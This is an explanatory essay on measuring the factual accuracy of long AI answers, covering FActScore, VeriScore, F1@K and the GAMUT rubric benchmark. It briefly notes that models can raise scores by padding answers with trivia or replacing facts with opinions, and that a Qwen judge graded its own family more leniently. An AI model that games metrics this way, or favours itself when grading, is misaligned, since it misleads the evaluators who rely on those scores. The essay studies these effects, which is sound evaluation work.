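1. Extract the claims. A language model rewrites the five sentences as ten short claims. The first sentence alone gives four, one each for Mary's place of birth, year of birth, father and mother.
2. Make each claim stand alone. Six of the ten depend on earlier text for their meaning, so the model replaces "she" with Mary's name and "the following year" with 1554.
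3. Drop what nobody can check. "Mary I was a tragic figure" is an opinion, so nine claims remain.
4. Search for evidence. The software uses each claim as a query to Google or Wikipedia and collects the passages that come back.
5. Label each claim. A judge compares the claim with the passages. Seven claims are supported. The date of death is contradicted, since Mary died in November 1558. Nothing confirms or rules out the fox.
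6. Compute precision. Seven of nine claims have support, which gives 78%.

Different rules would give the same paragraph a different score.

| Rule | Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Keep the opinion and count it as unsupported | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Keep the details of one event together, such as the place and year of birth | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Leave out claims with no evidence either way | 8 | 7 | 88% |

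All four rules are defensible, and published methods have used versions of most of them. A precision figure therefore means little unless the evaluator states the rules.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized the method with *FActScore*. They asked OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and Perplexity AI, for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Perplexity AI searches the web before it answers. Human annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, and a separate group checked the claims against English Wikipedia. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 claims, and each cost about $4 to check. When two people checked the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels.

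FActScore assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because both roughly meet these conditions. They also defined support relative to a chosen source, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits still counts against the model.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI 71.5%. The scores exclude biographies that a system declined to write, and ChatGPT declined 14%. Irrelevant claims count as failures. Annotators marked 11.1% of Perplexity AI's output as not supported and 14.8% as irrelevant, often because it had copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant claims, its precision would be about 85%, so more than half of its shortfall was irrelevance rather than hallucination.

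Human checking is expensive, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version and reported an error of less than 2 percentage points. But they got that figure by choosing the best variant for each system. The variant that came within 2 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was off by 9.9 points for Perplexity AI, and the one that came within a point for Perplexity AI was off by 5 to 7 points for the other two. Someone scoring a new model doesn't know in advance which variant will be more accurate, so Min and colleagues recommend running both.

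Their tests clearly show that a judge needs evidence to check claims against. When ChatGPT labelled InstructGPT's claims from memory, it estimated precision at 82%, almost double the human annotators' figure. With retrieved passages, its estimate fell to 48%.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended the method beyond biographies in 2024. It came with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that ask for long, detailed answers. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, describes the main change as replacing a fixed reference with a search engine, with GPT-3.5 as the language model and Google as the source. SAFE also added steps 2 and 3 of the procedure above. After extraction, a model rewrites each claim to remove vague references, then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check.

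*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that these additions were slow and unreliable. Processing 100 claims with GPT-4 took 35 minutes, and the relevance check sometimes threw out claims that could have been verified. The paper's method, VeriScore, combines the first three steps. The model reads one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, and extracts only verifiable claims about an event or a state. It keeps details together when they belong to the same event, so "Mary I was born in Greenwich in 1516" would be one claim.

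Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. This result overstates the gap because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove claims not worth checking, to save time and money. The annotators were then asked to choose the list with the least uncheckable content. The comparison shows that VeriScore extracts cleaner claims in a single step, but it didn't test SAFE's complete procedure.

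VeriScore also made it possible to compare models on several kinds of writing, and their ranking depended on the kind. Its final score accounts for both precision and recall. On biographies, the small open model Mistral 7B scored 30 and GPT-4o scored 57. On requests from conversations shared by ChatGPT users, Mistral scored 55 and GPT-4o scored 52. A model's score on biographies is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on other tasks.

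Later work has mostly made these methods cheaper or updated the models they use. Running VeriScore on 400 GPT-4o responses with commercial models cost $1,038, so Song and colleagues also trained small open models to run it. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the older FActScore, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster metric that builds on VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure and runs it with GPT-5.

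### Checkers that choose their own searches

SAFE runs a fixed number of searches per claim, and VeriScore runs one. Some newer checkers are agents, language models that can use tools and decide what to do next. They read the first results and then search again with better terms, as a person checking a difficult fact would.

Goren and colleagues built a claim checker for their work on making doubtful claims less specific. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and searches Wikipedia as often as needed. It checks each statement separately and labels it supported if it finds supporting evidence, or unsupported if it finds refuting evidence or none. The model and Wikipedia's search interface are both free to use, so other researchers can repeat the check.

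The agent's labels had a reported precision of 0.922 and recall of 0.905 when compared with human labels on 500 statements. Both figures describe the checker, not the essay. If "supported" is the positive label, humans agreed with 92.2% of the agent's "supported" labels, and the agent gave that label to 90.5% of the statements that humans labeled supported.

If 80 of every 100 statements in the sample were supported, the agent would pass about 72 of them and wrongly reject about 8. It would also wrongly pass about 6 of the other 20. Its estimate of the supported share would be 78.5%, close to the true 80%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But more than a third of the statements it marked as unsupported would be supported. A checker this good can therefore estimate a model's average quite well and still be a bad tool for deciding which sentences to delete.

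The validation also covers a narrow range of claims. Its 500 statements came from the method for making claims vaguer, and a vague statement is often easier to confirm than a precise one. I expect lower accuracy on the long, interpretive claims in a history essay.

### Claim-level figures from the laboratories

AI companies publish some claim-level results in system cards, the reports on safety and performance that accompany new models. One recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from 6 August. A judge with web access looked for factual errors in responses to three sets of prompts:

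- prompts typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations
- conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

OpenAI reports both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model, on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were more than 60% lower on the high-stakes questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to cause hallucinations, so the underlying rates don't describe ordinary use. The card's section on hallucinations gives no accuracy figure for the judge.

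Absolute rates on more ordinary prompts are available for an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for that model lists errors in 0.8% of claims and a major error in 5.8% of responses. For GPT-5 Thinking, Aigazine gives 1.1% and 7.3%.

The two measures can also change by different amounts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. The share of responses with an error fell by only 3%, and Karo Zieminski's newsletter attributes this smaller improvement to the newer model putting more facts into each answer.

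A few extra claims per response are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the older model made 20 claims per response, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 64% of its responses would contain at least one error. If the newer model's error rate per claim were 23% lower but it made 25 claims per response, about 62% of its responses would contain at least one error.

This calculation treats "23% more likely to be correct" as 23% fewer errors. Taken literally, the phrase means the older model was right at most 81% of the time, since a 23% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. That is possible, because the test used conversations in which users had reported a false statement. Mowshowitz notes that such a test also gives any new model a small advantage, since it consists of the old model's failures.

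OpenAI's figures aren't comparable with FActScore or VeriScore, even for the same text, because OpenAI's judge looks for errors, while the academic methods check for support. In the paragraph about Mary I, a judge looking for errors would certainly flag the date of death but might not flag the claim about the tame fox. If it missed the fox, the error rate would be one in nine. VeriScore would count both claims as unsupported, for a rate of two in nine.

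### Opinion, interpretation, argument and fiction

Much of a normal essay isn't true or false in the way a date of birth is. Each method treats this material differently, but none really evaluates it.

FActScore extracts every statement in a text, including opinions. Min and colleagues accept that it doesn't suit debatable or open-ended text, so they kept to biographies, but even these contained some opinions. In one case, Perplexity AI repeated a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman as if it were a fact. The annotators marked the claim as not supported, even though the Wikipedia article quoted the same words. Of 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined, 5 were subjective statements like this one.

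That rule seems right for the Boseman case, because the model had removed the attribution and so turned a factual claim that anyone can check ("A critic called his achievements heroic") into an opinion ("His achievements were heroic"). But it would also penalise a student's essay for having a thesis.

SAFE also extracts opinions and relies on its relevance check to filter them out. In the comparison without that check, its lists of claims included "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". VeriScore instead instructs the extracting model to ignore advice, opinions and fictional events. The number of claims VeriScore finds per sentence varies as it should.

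| Type of text, written by GPT-4 | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 2.31 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Responses to requests that ChatGPT users had shared | 0.92 |
| Short stories | 0.03 |

The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a typical one yielded about one claim. That is sensible, since invented details in fiction are not hallucinations. But VeriScore's formula gives 0 to any response without a supported claim, so a good story with nothing to check gets the same score as a biography in which every claim is wrong. Song and colleagues report the stories separately for this reason. Anyone who applies the method to a mixed set of prompts should do the same, or record responses with nothing to check as not applicable.

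Interpretation is harder to handle because it looks like fact. One of their examples is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. This is more than opinion, since historians can argue about it with evidence, but a search result is unlikely to settle it. If the extractor keeps the claim, the judge will probably find no direct support and count it against the model, but if the claim is dropped, the score leaves out what may be the most important sentence in the essay.

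Splitting an essay into claims also loses the argument that connects them. An essay might correctly state that a country cut its taxes in 2010 and that its economy grew in 2011, then conclude that the tax cut caused the growth. Both facts pass, but the conclusion either becomes another claim with no clear evidence or is left out, and no step checks whether it follows from the facts.

Excluding sentences that produce no claim is still better than scoring them as false, but the score then covers less of the essay than it appears to. An essay with three correct dates and five pages of bad reasoning can have a precision of 100%. A model could also improve its score by replacing facts with opinions. If the share of sentences that produced no claim were published, readers would at least know how much of the essay the score leaves out.

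### How the checks go wrong

Splitting a sentence into too many claims can distort its score. SAFE extracted four claims from one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last is doubtful, the sentence still scores 75%. If the house were not a Napoleonic museum, that one mistake would count three times and the sentence would score 25%. Over-splitting produces many short claims that share most of their words. Claims in FActScore's data average 7 words, compared with 12 for those VeriScore's method extracted from answers to general questions, so the two methods count different units.

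When a claim loses its context, the search may have too little information to find the right evidence. FActScore's extractor produced "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, without saying who "he" was. Replacing the pronoun with his name fixes that case, but some sentences were vague from the start. Song and colleagues cite a claim that a journal published a systematic review on nicotine in 2019, with nothing to identify the review. Such claims usually end up among those with no clear evidence, where they can't be told apart from invented ones. A missing name can also lead to an invented claim being marked as supported, if the search finds someone else who fits the description.

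### True claims that mislead together

Suppose a model writes that a charity's treasurer resigned in March and that auditors found money missing in April. Both statements are true, but the treasurer resigned because of illness and had nothing to do with the missing money. Every claim passes, yet the reader wrongly believes the two events are connected. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text with implicit deception, a limitation that is hard to avoid when claims are checked separately.

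Sometimes the problem is a single word that connects two facts. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Confirming the victory and the reputation doesn't confirm that one strengthened the other. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, point out that an account of how an object developed can also be wrong when every milestone is correct but they are in the wrong order.

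I know of no good estimate of how often true claims mislead together, but evidence suggests that precision barely changes when an answer omits its main point. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) altered responses to 6,733 questions. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, they removed the sentence identifying him as Apache from one version of the answer and called him Sioux in another. Across the dataset, FActScore stayed about the same when the key fact was missing and fell by only about 5% to 7% when it was wrong. A typical response had 20 to 30 claims, so one missing or false claim had little effect on the average.

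### Unsupported does not mean false

Most of these methods label each claim as supported or unsupported. Calling every unsupported claim a hallucination can be misleading, as hand-labelled data from Song and colleagues show. Their annotators compared 320 claims with Google search results.

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| No conclusive evidence | 135 | 42.2% |

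The hallucination rate is 45% if every claim without support counts as false, and 2.8% if only contradicted claims do. The real rate lies between the two, and these data can't narrow it down. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues spent the rest of their work treating contradicted claims and those neither supported nor contradicted as one group. They later examined a separate sample of claims from GPT-4o. In that sample, the automatic check had marked as unsupported a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the search results mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, but none contradicted the claim either.

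Min and colleagues also examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI, which were more often false. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For another 7, the annotators inferred an error because the relevant page didn't mention something it should have, such as an actor's part in a well-known film. That inference is reasonable for a major film role but much weaker for a donation to charity, another of their examples. The annotators made mistakes on 3 of the 30, usually because the fact appeared on a different page.

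The choice of source also affects the unsupported count more than the supported one. *FactAlign* (2024) reports a test of SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. The counts from the two sources had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. The FactAlign team concluded that the change made very little difference, which is fair for ranking models, but the lower correlation is the relevant one for quoting a hallucination rate.

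The problem is worst for obscure subjects. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. The model may have known less about obscure people and invented more, but Wikipedia also contains less about them, so it is less likely to support a true detail. Either explanation could account for the fall, and the scores can't distinguish between them. Perplexity AI's precision also fell by half, even though it could search the web. The study included only people with Wikipedia pages.

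Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, show how much sparse evidence can lower a score. They asked six newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for biographies of the same 183 people and checked the claims automatically against retrieved Wikipedia passages. Precision was between 6% and 14%, compared with 58% for the original ChatGPT when people checked its claims in 2023. The newer models were unlikely to be that much worse. The passages provided an average of only about 11 reference facts per biography, while the models made roughly 30 to 40 claims, so the passages probably couldn't have confirmed most of the claims even if they were true.

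Jafari and colleagues report contradicted and unsupported claims separately, and the unsupported group was the largest for every model. Publishing the shares of supported, contradicted and unsupported claims lets readers see that a low score may be due to the search rather than the model. Having a person with better sources check a sample of the unsupported claims would show how many of them were false.

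## Scoring omissions and giving claims different weights

Even a perfect claim checker checks only what a model wrote. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one small open model with five methods meant to make it more factual, then compared the results on 490 biography requests. The version trained with FAITH had the highest precision, at 37%, against 35% for the untrained model. But its biographies were about one sentence long and averaged 0.4 supported claims, while the untrained model's averaged 12.

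Precision therefore needs to be paired with a measure that falls when an answer leaves things out. The usual choice is recall, the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in the scored answer. Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to decide which facts a good answer should contain.

### A target number of facts

The researchers behind SAFE and LongFact avoided that decision by setting a target for the number of facts and ignoring which facts they were. Their measure is called F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Song and colleagues adopted it for VeriScore. If a response makes n claims and v of them are supported, then

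precision P = v/n

recall R = min(v/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

A response with no supported claims scores 0. Otherwise, F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so one perfect sentence can't score well. At K = 20, a response whose only claim is supported has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, and its F1@K is just under 0.10.

Changing K can change which of two responses scores higher. The table compares two invented responses, a short one with no errors and a longer one with twice as many supported claims but ten unsupported ones.

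| Response | K = 10 | K = 15 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 30 claims, 20 supported | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The short response scores higher than the long one when K is below 15, and lower when K is above 15. Published values of K vary widely. Amatya and colleagues used 20 for biographies and 19 for general factual requests, while the FactAlign training method used 100.

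*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats K as the number of supported facts a user wants, on the grounds that nobody can define the complete set for an open question. That is sensible if users say how much detail they want, but most don't. Song and colleagues instead set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested. A model's score then depends on the other models in the comparison, and adding a few verbose models lowers the recall of the rest. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. F1@K scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same K.

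F1@K also sets a confidence threshold for each claim, as the penalty does for short answers, although none of these papers works it out. While v is below K, the formula simplifies to 2v/(n + K). Adding one more claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is above v/(n + K), which is half the current score. For example, a response with 18 claims, 15 of them supported, scores 0.79 at K = 20, so another claim is worth adding if it has at least a 40% chance of being supported. Once the response reaches K supported claims, recall can't rise any further, and the threshold jumps to roughly the response's precision. With 20 of 22 claims supported, it is 91%. F1@K therefore encourages a model to guess until it reaches the target and to be very cautious afterwards, which is hard to justify by what a reader needs.

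A larger problem is that any supported claim counts towards K, even one irrelevant to the question. Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant claims from the count. For models that wrote at length, precision then fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because two of the researchers checked a sample of the removals and agreed with only 55% of them.

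Training can make this padding worse. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for precision and relevance raised precision by 23.1 points, and the trained model's answers beat the original model's 54.4% of the time. A strong reward for detail produced 88% more factual claims than the original model made, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. Counting facts does little to prevent padding unless a separate check confirms that the facts are relevant.

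### Listing the facts that matter

Jafari and colleagues replace the target number with a list of specific facts. For each question, their software retrieves documents, extracts short factual statements from them and merges near-duplicates. A judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for both relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and salience (how central it is). The software rescales each rating to between 0 and 1 and adds the two, giving the fact an importance between 0 and 2. Finally, a judge decides whether the response states or clearly implies each fact.

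Plain recall is the number of facts covered divided by the number on the list. Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. The paragraph about Mary I in the previous section shows the difference. The facts and ratings here are made up for illustration.

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
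| Became queen in July 1553 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Restored Catholicism in England | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | No |
| Had about 280 Protestants burned for heresy | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | No |
| Died in November 1558 | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | No, says 1557 |
| Married Philip of Spain in 1554 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Was born in Greenwich in 1516 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Was the daughter of Catherine of Aragon | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | Yes |

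The paragraph covers four of the seven facts, so its plain recall is 57%. Its weighted recall is 5/10.5, or 48%, because it leaves out what Mary did as queen. This omission does not affect its precision, which is 78%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies, LongFact prompts and a third set called LongForm. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per response and GPT-4o-mini about 38. The extra claims bought Gemini very little, with a recall of 44.4% against 42.6%, and its precision was 10 points lower. (The paper's text gives 44.4% as GPT-4o-mini's F1, but the results table gives 36.8%.)

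The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Recall on biographies was only 3% to 11%. The lists of facts averaged about 11 items, so a typical biography covered at most one of them. One likely reason is that the instruction for extracting facts asks for "something unusual about the topic" and warns against general statements. A list of unusual facts is a poor standard for an ordinary biography, because a model could write a good one without including them.

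The importance ratings showed that models covered the few most important facts better than the whole list, so a plain recall figure can understate how much important information an answer contains. But the two ratings are less distinct than the formula suggests, because the judge's instructions define both by how much a fact helps to answer the question.

### When the key fact is missing or wrong

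Wanner and colleagues' altered answers, such as the one that calls Geronimo a Sioux, allow a direct test of importance weighting. A judge labelled each claim in a response as vital, okay or less important, and the researchers recalculated precision using only the vital claims. They did the same for recall, using reference facts drawn from source documents. The table shows the results for the 3,000 questions with a single answer.

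| Measure | Unaltered answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all reference facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital reference facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

When the key fact was wrong, precision fell by 24 points on vital claims but by only 6 on all claims. When the key fact was missing, neither precision score changed much, but recall on vital claims fell by almost half.

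The alarm in the last row flags nine in ten of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the unaltered ones. If one answer in ten had a falsified key fact, only about 18% of the flagged answers would be falsified ones. Some of the other flags would still be useful, since unaltered answers can contain real errors too.

Importance weighting helped much less with open-ended requests such as biographies, where a wrong key fact lowered vital precision by 7 points and ordinary precision by 5. The judge had labelled 11 of the 29 claims in an average open-ended answer as vital, compared with 4 of 22 for single-answer questions, so one error still had little effect. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation or achievements, and they leave open where the weights should come from. This is a serious gap for scoring essays,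 where the weights are least clear.

Oddly, in both recall rows, answers with a *wrong* key fact scored higher than answers that left it out. This is probably because deleting the key fact often removed a whole sentence, along with other facts. Recall cannot correct the ranking, because it gives a false statement the same zero as an omission. In the Mary I example, the wrong year of death counts as "not covered", as it would if the paragraph had never mentioned her death.

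A reader may notice that an answer omits a fact and look it up, but an answer that contradicts the fact, by saying something incompatible with it, leaves them with a false belief.

### GAMUT and its checklists

GAMUT, which Chen and colleagues at Meta AI released in August 2026, is the benchmark that treats this difference most carefully. It has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they are looking at, such as what a dish is, what goes into it and how to make it. A good answer takes several paragraphs.

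GAMUT gives each question a rubric, which describes what a complete answer should contain. A plain list of required facts misrepresents many questions, because an answer may need only a few examples from a large set, or may need to give steps in the right order. But judges become inconsistent when they have to weigh coverage, order and importance at once. GAMUT therefore describes a good answer in a structured form, then uses fixed rules to convert that description into simple checks.

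The structured form has five types of item.

| Item type | Example | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | The name of the dish | One check |
| Strict list, where every entry is required | The core ingredients | One check per entry |
| Flexible list, where an answer needs enough entries but no particular one | Dishes that use a certain ingredient | One or two checks for a minimum number, plus extra credit for naming more |
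| Process | The steps of a recipe | One check per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | Why a lead-based glaze runs when a potter fires it | One check for the related thing, plus one per aspect of the connection |

A list or process can also have a "meta-insight", a general point that isn't in any single entry, such as that a dish nearly always contains some kind of red meat. The meta-insight counts as one more check.

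Every item also belongs to one of three tiers. A correct answer must have the Answer-Critical items, Valuable items clearly improve the answer, and Context items are helpful background. Checks for required content keep their item's tier, while checks for optional content go one tier lower.

Suppose an Answer-Critical flexible list names seven dishes. It becomes one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven Valuable checks, one per dish. An answer that names any two dishes passes the Answer-Critical check and two Valuable checks, and each additional dish passes another Valuable check. For lists of more than seven entries, a few checks with higher minimums replace the one-per-entry checks, so that one long list doesn't dominate the rubric.

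The order check for a process passes if the steps an answer includes are in the right sequence, even if others are missing. Read literally, this rule means that an answer with only one step can't fail the order check, though it would still lose credit on the checks for the other steps.

Almost every question needs this extra structure. Flexible lists appear in 86% of the rubrics, and only 2% consist entirely of simple facts. The average rubric has 15.2 checks, of which 5.9 are Answer-Critical, 5.8 Valuable and 3.5 Context.

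### Penalising contradictions more than omissions

The judge gives one of four verdicts for each check. Suppose the rubric requires an engine displacement of 269 cubic inches. An answer of 268.5 meets the check, "between 250 and 300" partly meets it, and 340 contradicts it. If the answer omits the displacement, the verdict is "missing".

Let M, P, S and C be the numbers of checks in a tier that the answer meets, partly meets, misses and contradicts. The tier's score is

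s = (M + 0.5P − 2C)/(M + P + S + 2C)

which runs from −1 to 1. A contradiction subtracts 2 from the top and also counts as two checks at the bottom.

Two invented answers, each with ten checks in one tier, show the effect. The first meets six checks, partly meets two and misses two. Its score is

(6 + 1)/10 = 0.70

The second meets seven, partly meets one and contradicts two:

(7 + 0.5 − 4)/(7 + 1 + 4) = 3.5/12 ≈ 0.29

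The second answer contains more correct material but scores less than half as much as the first. Without the two false statements, it would have scored 0.75, more than the first.

The overall score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.6 for Answer-Critical, 0.3 for Valuable and 0.1 for Context. For example, an answer with the first result above as its Answer-Critical score, the second as its Valuable score and 0.50 as its Context score would total about 0.56. Because the tiers differ in size, the gap between a critical check and a minor one is smaller than the gap between their tiers' weights. In a rubric of average size, meeting one more Answer-Critical check adds about 10 points out of 100, compared with 5 for a Valuable check and 3 for a Context check.

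The formula also implies a confidence threshold, which the GAMUT paper does not calculate. Suppose an answer meets eight of ten checks and misses one, and the model is unsure about the fact the last check asks for. If it leaves the fact out, the tier scores 8/10 = 0.80. If it states the fact correctly, the score is 0.90. If it gets the fact wrong, the score is (8 − 2)/(8 + 1 + 2) = 6/11, or about 0.55. With probability p of being right, stating the fact pays if

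0.90p + 0.55(1 − p) > 0.80

which, with the unrounded 6/11, means p must be above about 72%.

On a short question, a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%. The threshold is higher here because a contradiction also increases the denominator, which lowers the score more when the rest of the answer is good. If the other nine checks were all missing, the threshold would be about 65%. The tier weights don't affect the threshold because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

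Chen and colleagues chose −2 so that a falsehood would lower the score more than an omission, but other values do that too. If the stakes are higher or lower, an evaluator can replace both 2s in the formula with another number. The table shows how several values affect the second invented answer and the decision about the doubtful fact.

| Weight of a contradiction | Score with 7 met, 1 partly met, 2 contradicted | Confidence needed to state the doubtful fact |
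|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 72% |
| 4 | −0.03 | 83% |
| 9 | −0.40 | 90% |

This scheme solves two of the problems with scoring an essay claim by claim. The rubric fixes the number of checks in advance, so a model can't raise its score by adding trivia. It also shows what a model left out, though not why. Meta gave the models only the image and the question and didn't tell them about the penalty, so the scores show how cautious the models are by default rather than how well they can follow a stated rule.

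### What the models scored

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge and also had the best score, 58.7%. The table shows seven of the models. The last column comes from a version of the benchmark without images, in which each question names its subject.

| Model | Score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted | Score without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 73.7 |
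| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 59.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1% | 11.5% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4% | 12.1% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% | 17.7 |

Omissions far outnumber contradictions for every model, so a benchmark that measured only precision would miss most of the differences between them. The penalty for contradictions still affects the ranking. Qwen3-VL 235B met almost 10 percentage points more checks than GPT-4o but ranked just below it because it contradicted more than twice as many.

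The last column is more relevant to someone scoring written answers to written questions. The paper describes the loss from having to recognise the object as fairly uniform, at roughly 10 to 20 points for nearly every model. But when the question named the subject, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 6.8 points and GPT-4o gained 22.3. The ranking from strong to weak models stays broadly the same, but models with similar scores change places, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from third to fifth.

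To test whether the results depend on the judge, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL 235B grade all 14 models again. Claude produced the same ranking as Gemini, with every score within 1.8 points. Gemini and Claude also agreed closely on each other's answers, so neither seems to favour its own. Qwen was more lenient, by 4 to 11 points. Its largest increase, 11 points, went to itself, and its second largest went to a smaller Qwen model, although Chen and colleagues write that no judge favours its own answers. Under its own grading, Qwen3-VL 235B moved ahead of GPT-4o. This pattern could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to let a model grade its own family.

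The test compares language-model judges with one another, not with human graders, so it shows that the scores are consistent but not that they are correct. Changing the judge also can't reveal a bias in the rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the first drafts of the rubrics, and Gemini models took three of the top four places. Human annotators revised every rubric, but a model may still have an advantage when the rubric started as its own draft of what a complete answer should include. Using rubrics drafted by a different company's model would show how large any such advantage is.

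### What a checklist misses

GAMUT doesn't penalise false statements that are unrelated to its checks. Under its rules, naming a dish outside a flexible list "neither helps nor hurts". This is fair to an answer that names a real dish missing from the rubric, but an invented dish gets the same treatment. GAMUT also wouldn't penalise the claim about Mary I's tame fox, since no one would think to write a check for it. Its contradiction figures therefore measure the share of checks a model contradicts, not how often it hallucinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted 4.1% of checks, but its answers could contain any number of other falsehoods.

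The rubrics of some medical benchmarks often miss errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested three benchmarks, including HealthBench, whose rubrics come from a large panel of clinicians. They took model answers to health questions, inserted one error into each and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold error in a dose scored the same as the safe original.

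HealthBench reached 0.599, the best of the three, on a scale where 1 means the original always scores higher than the version with an inserted error and 0.5 is chance. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and wrong numerical cut-offs were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these mattered.

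Checks on particular facts help. When Farrow and colleagues removed them in a separate test on difficult hallucinations, ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Most of GAMUT's checks are of this kind, and it has a verdict for contradictions, so it may do better than the medical rubrics, though nobody can write a check for every mistake a model might make.

Checking claims one by one can fill part of this gap. Farrow and colleagues ran a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs that the HealthBench rubrics had scored as ties, and it flagged the inserted error in about 78% of them. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but without an independent check they couldn't tell how many of those were real errors. Because rubrics miss unexpected falsehoods and claim checkers miss omissions, an evaluator who can run both should report a rubric score and a precision figure side by side. A combined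 score would hide whether an answer contains falsehoods or leaves something out.

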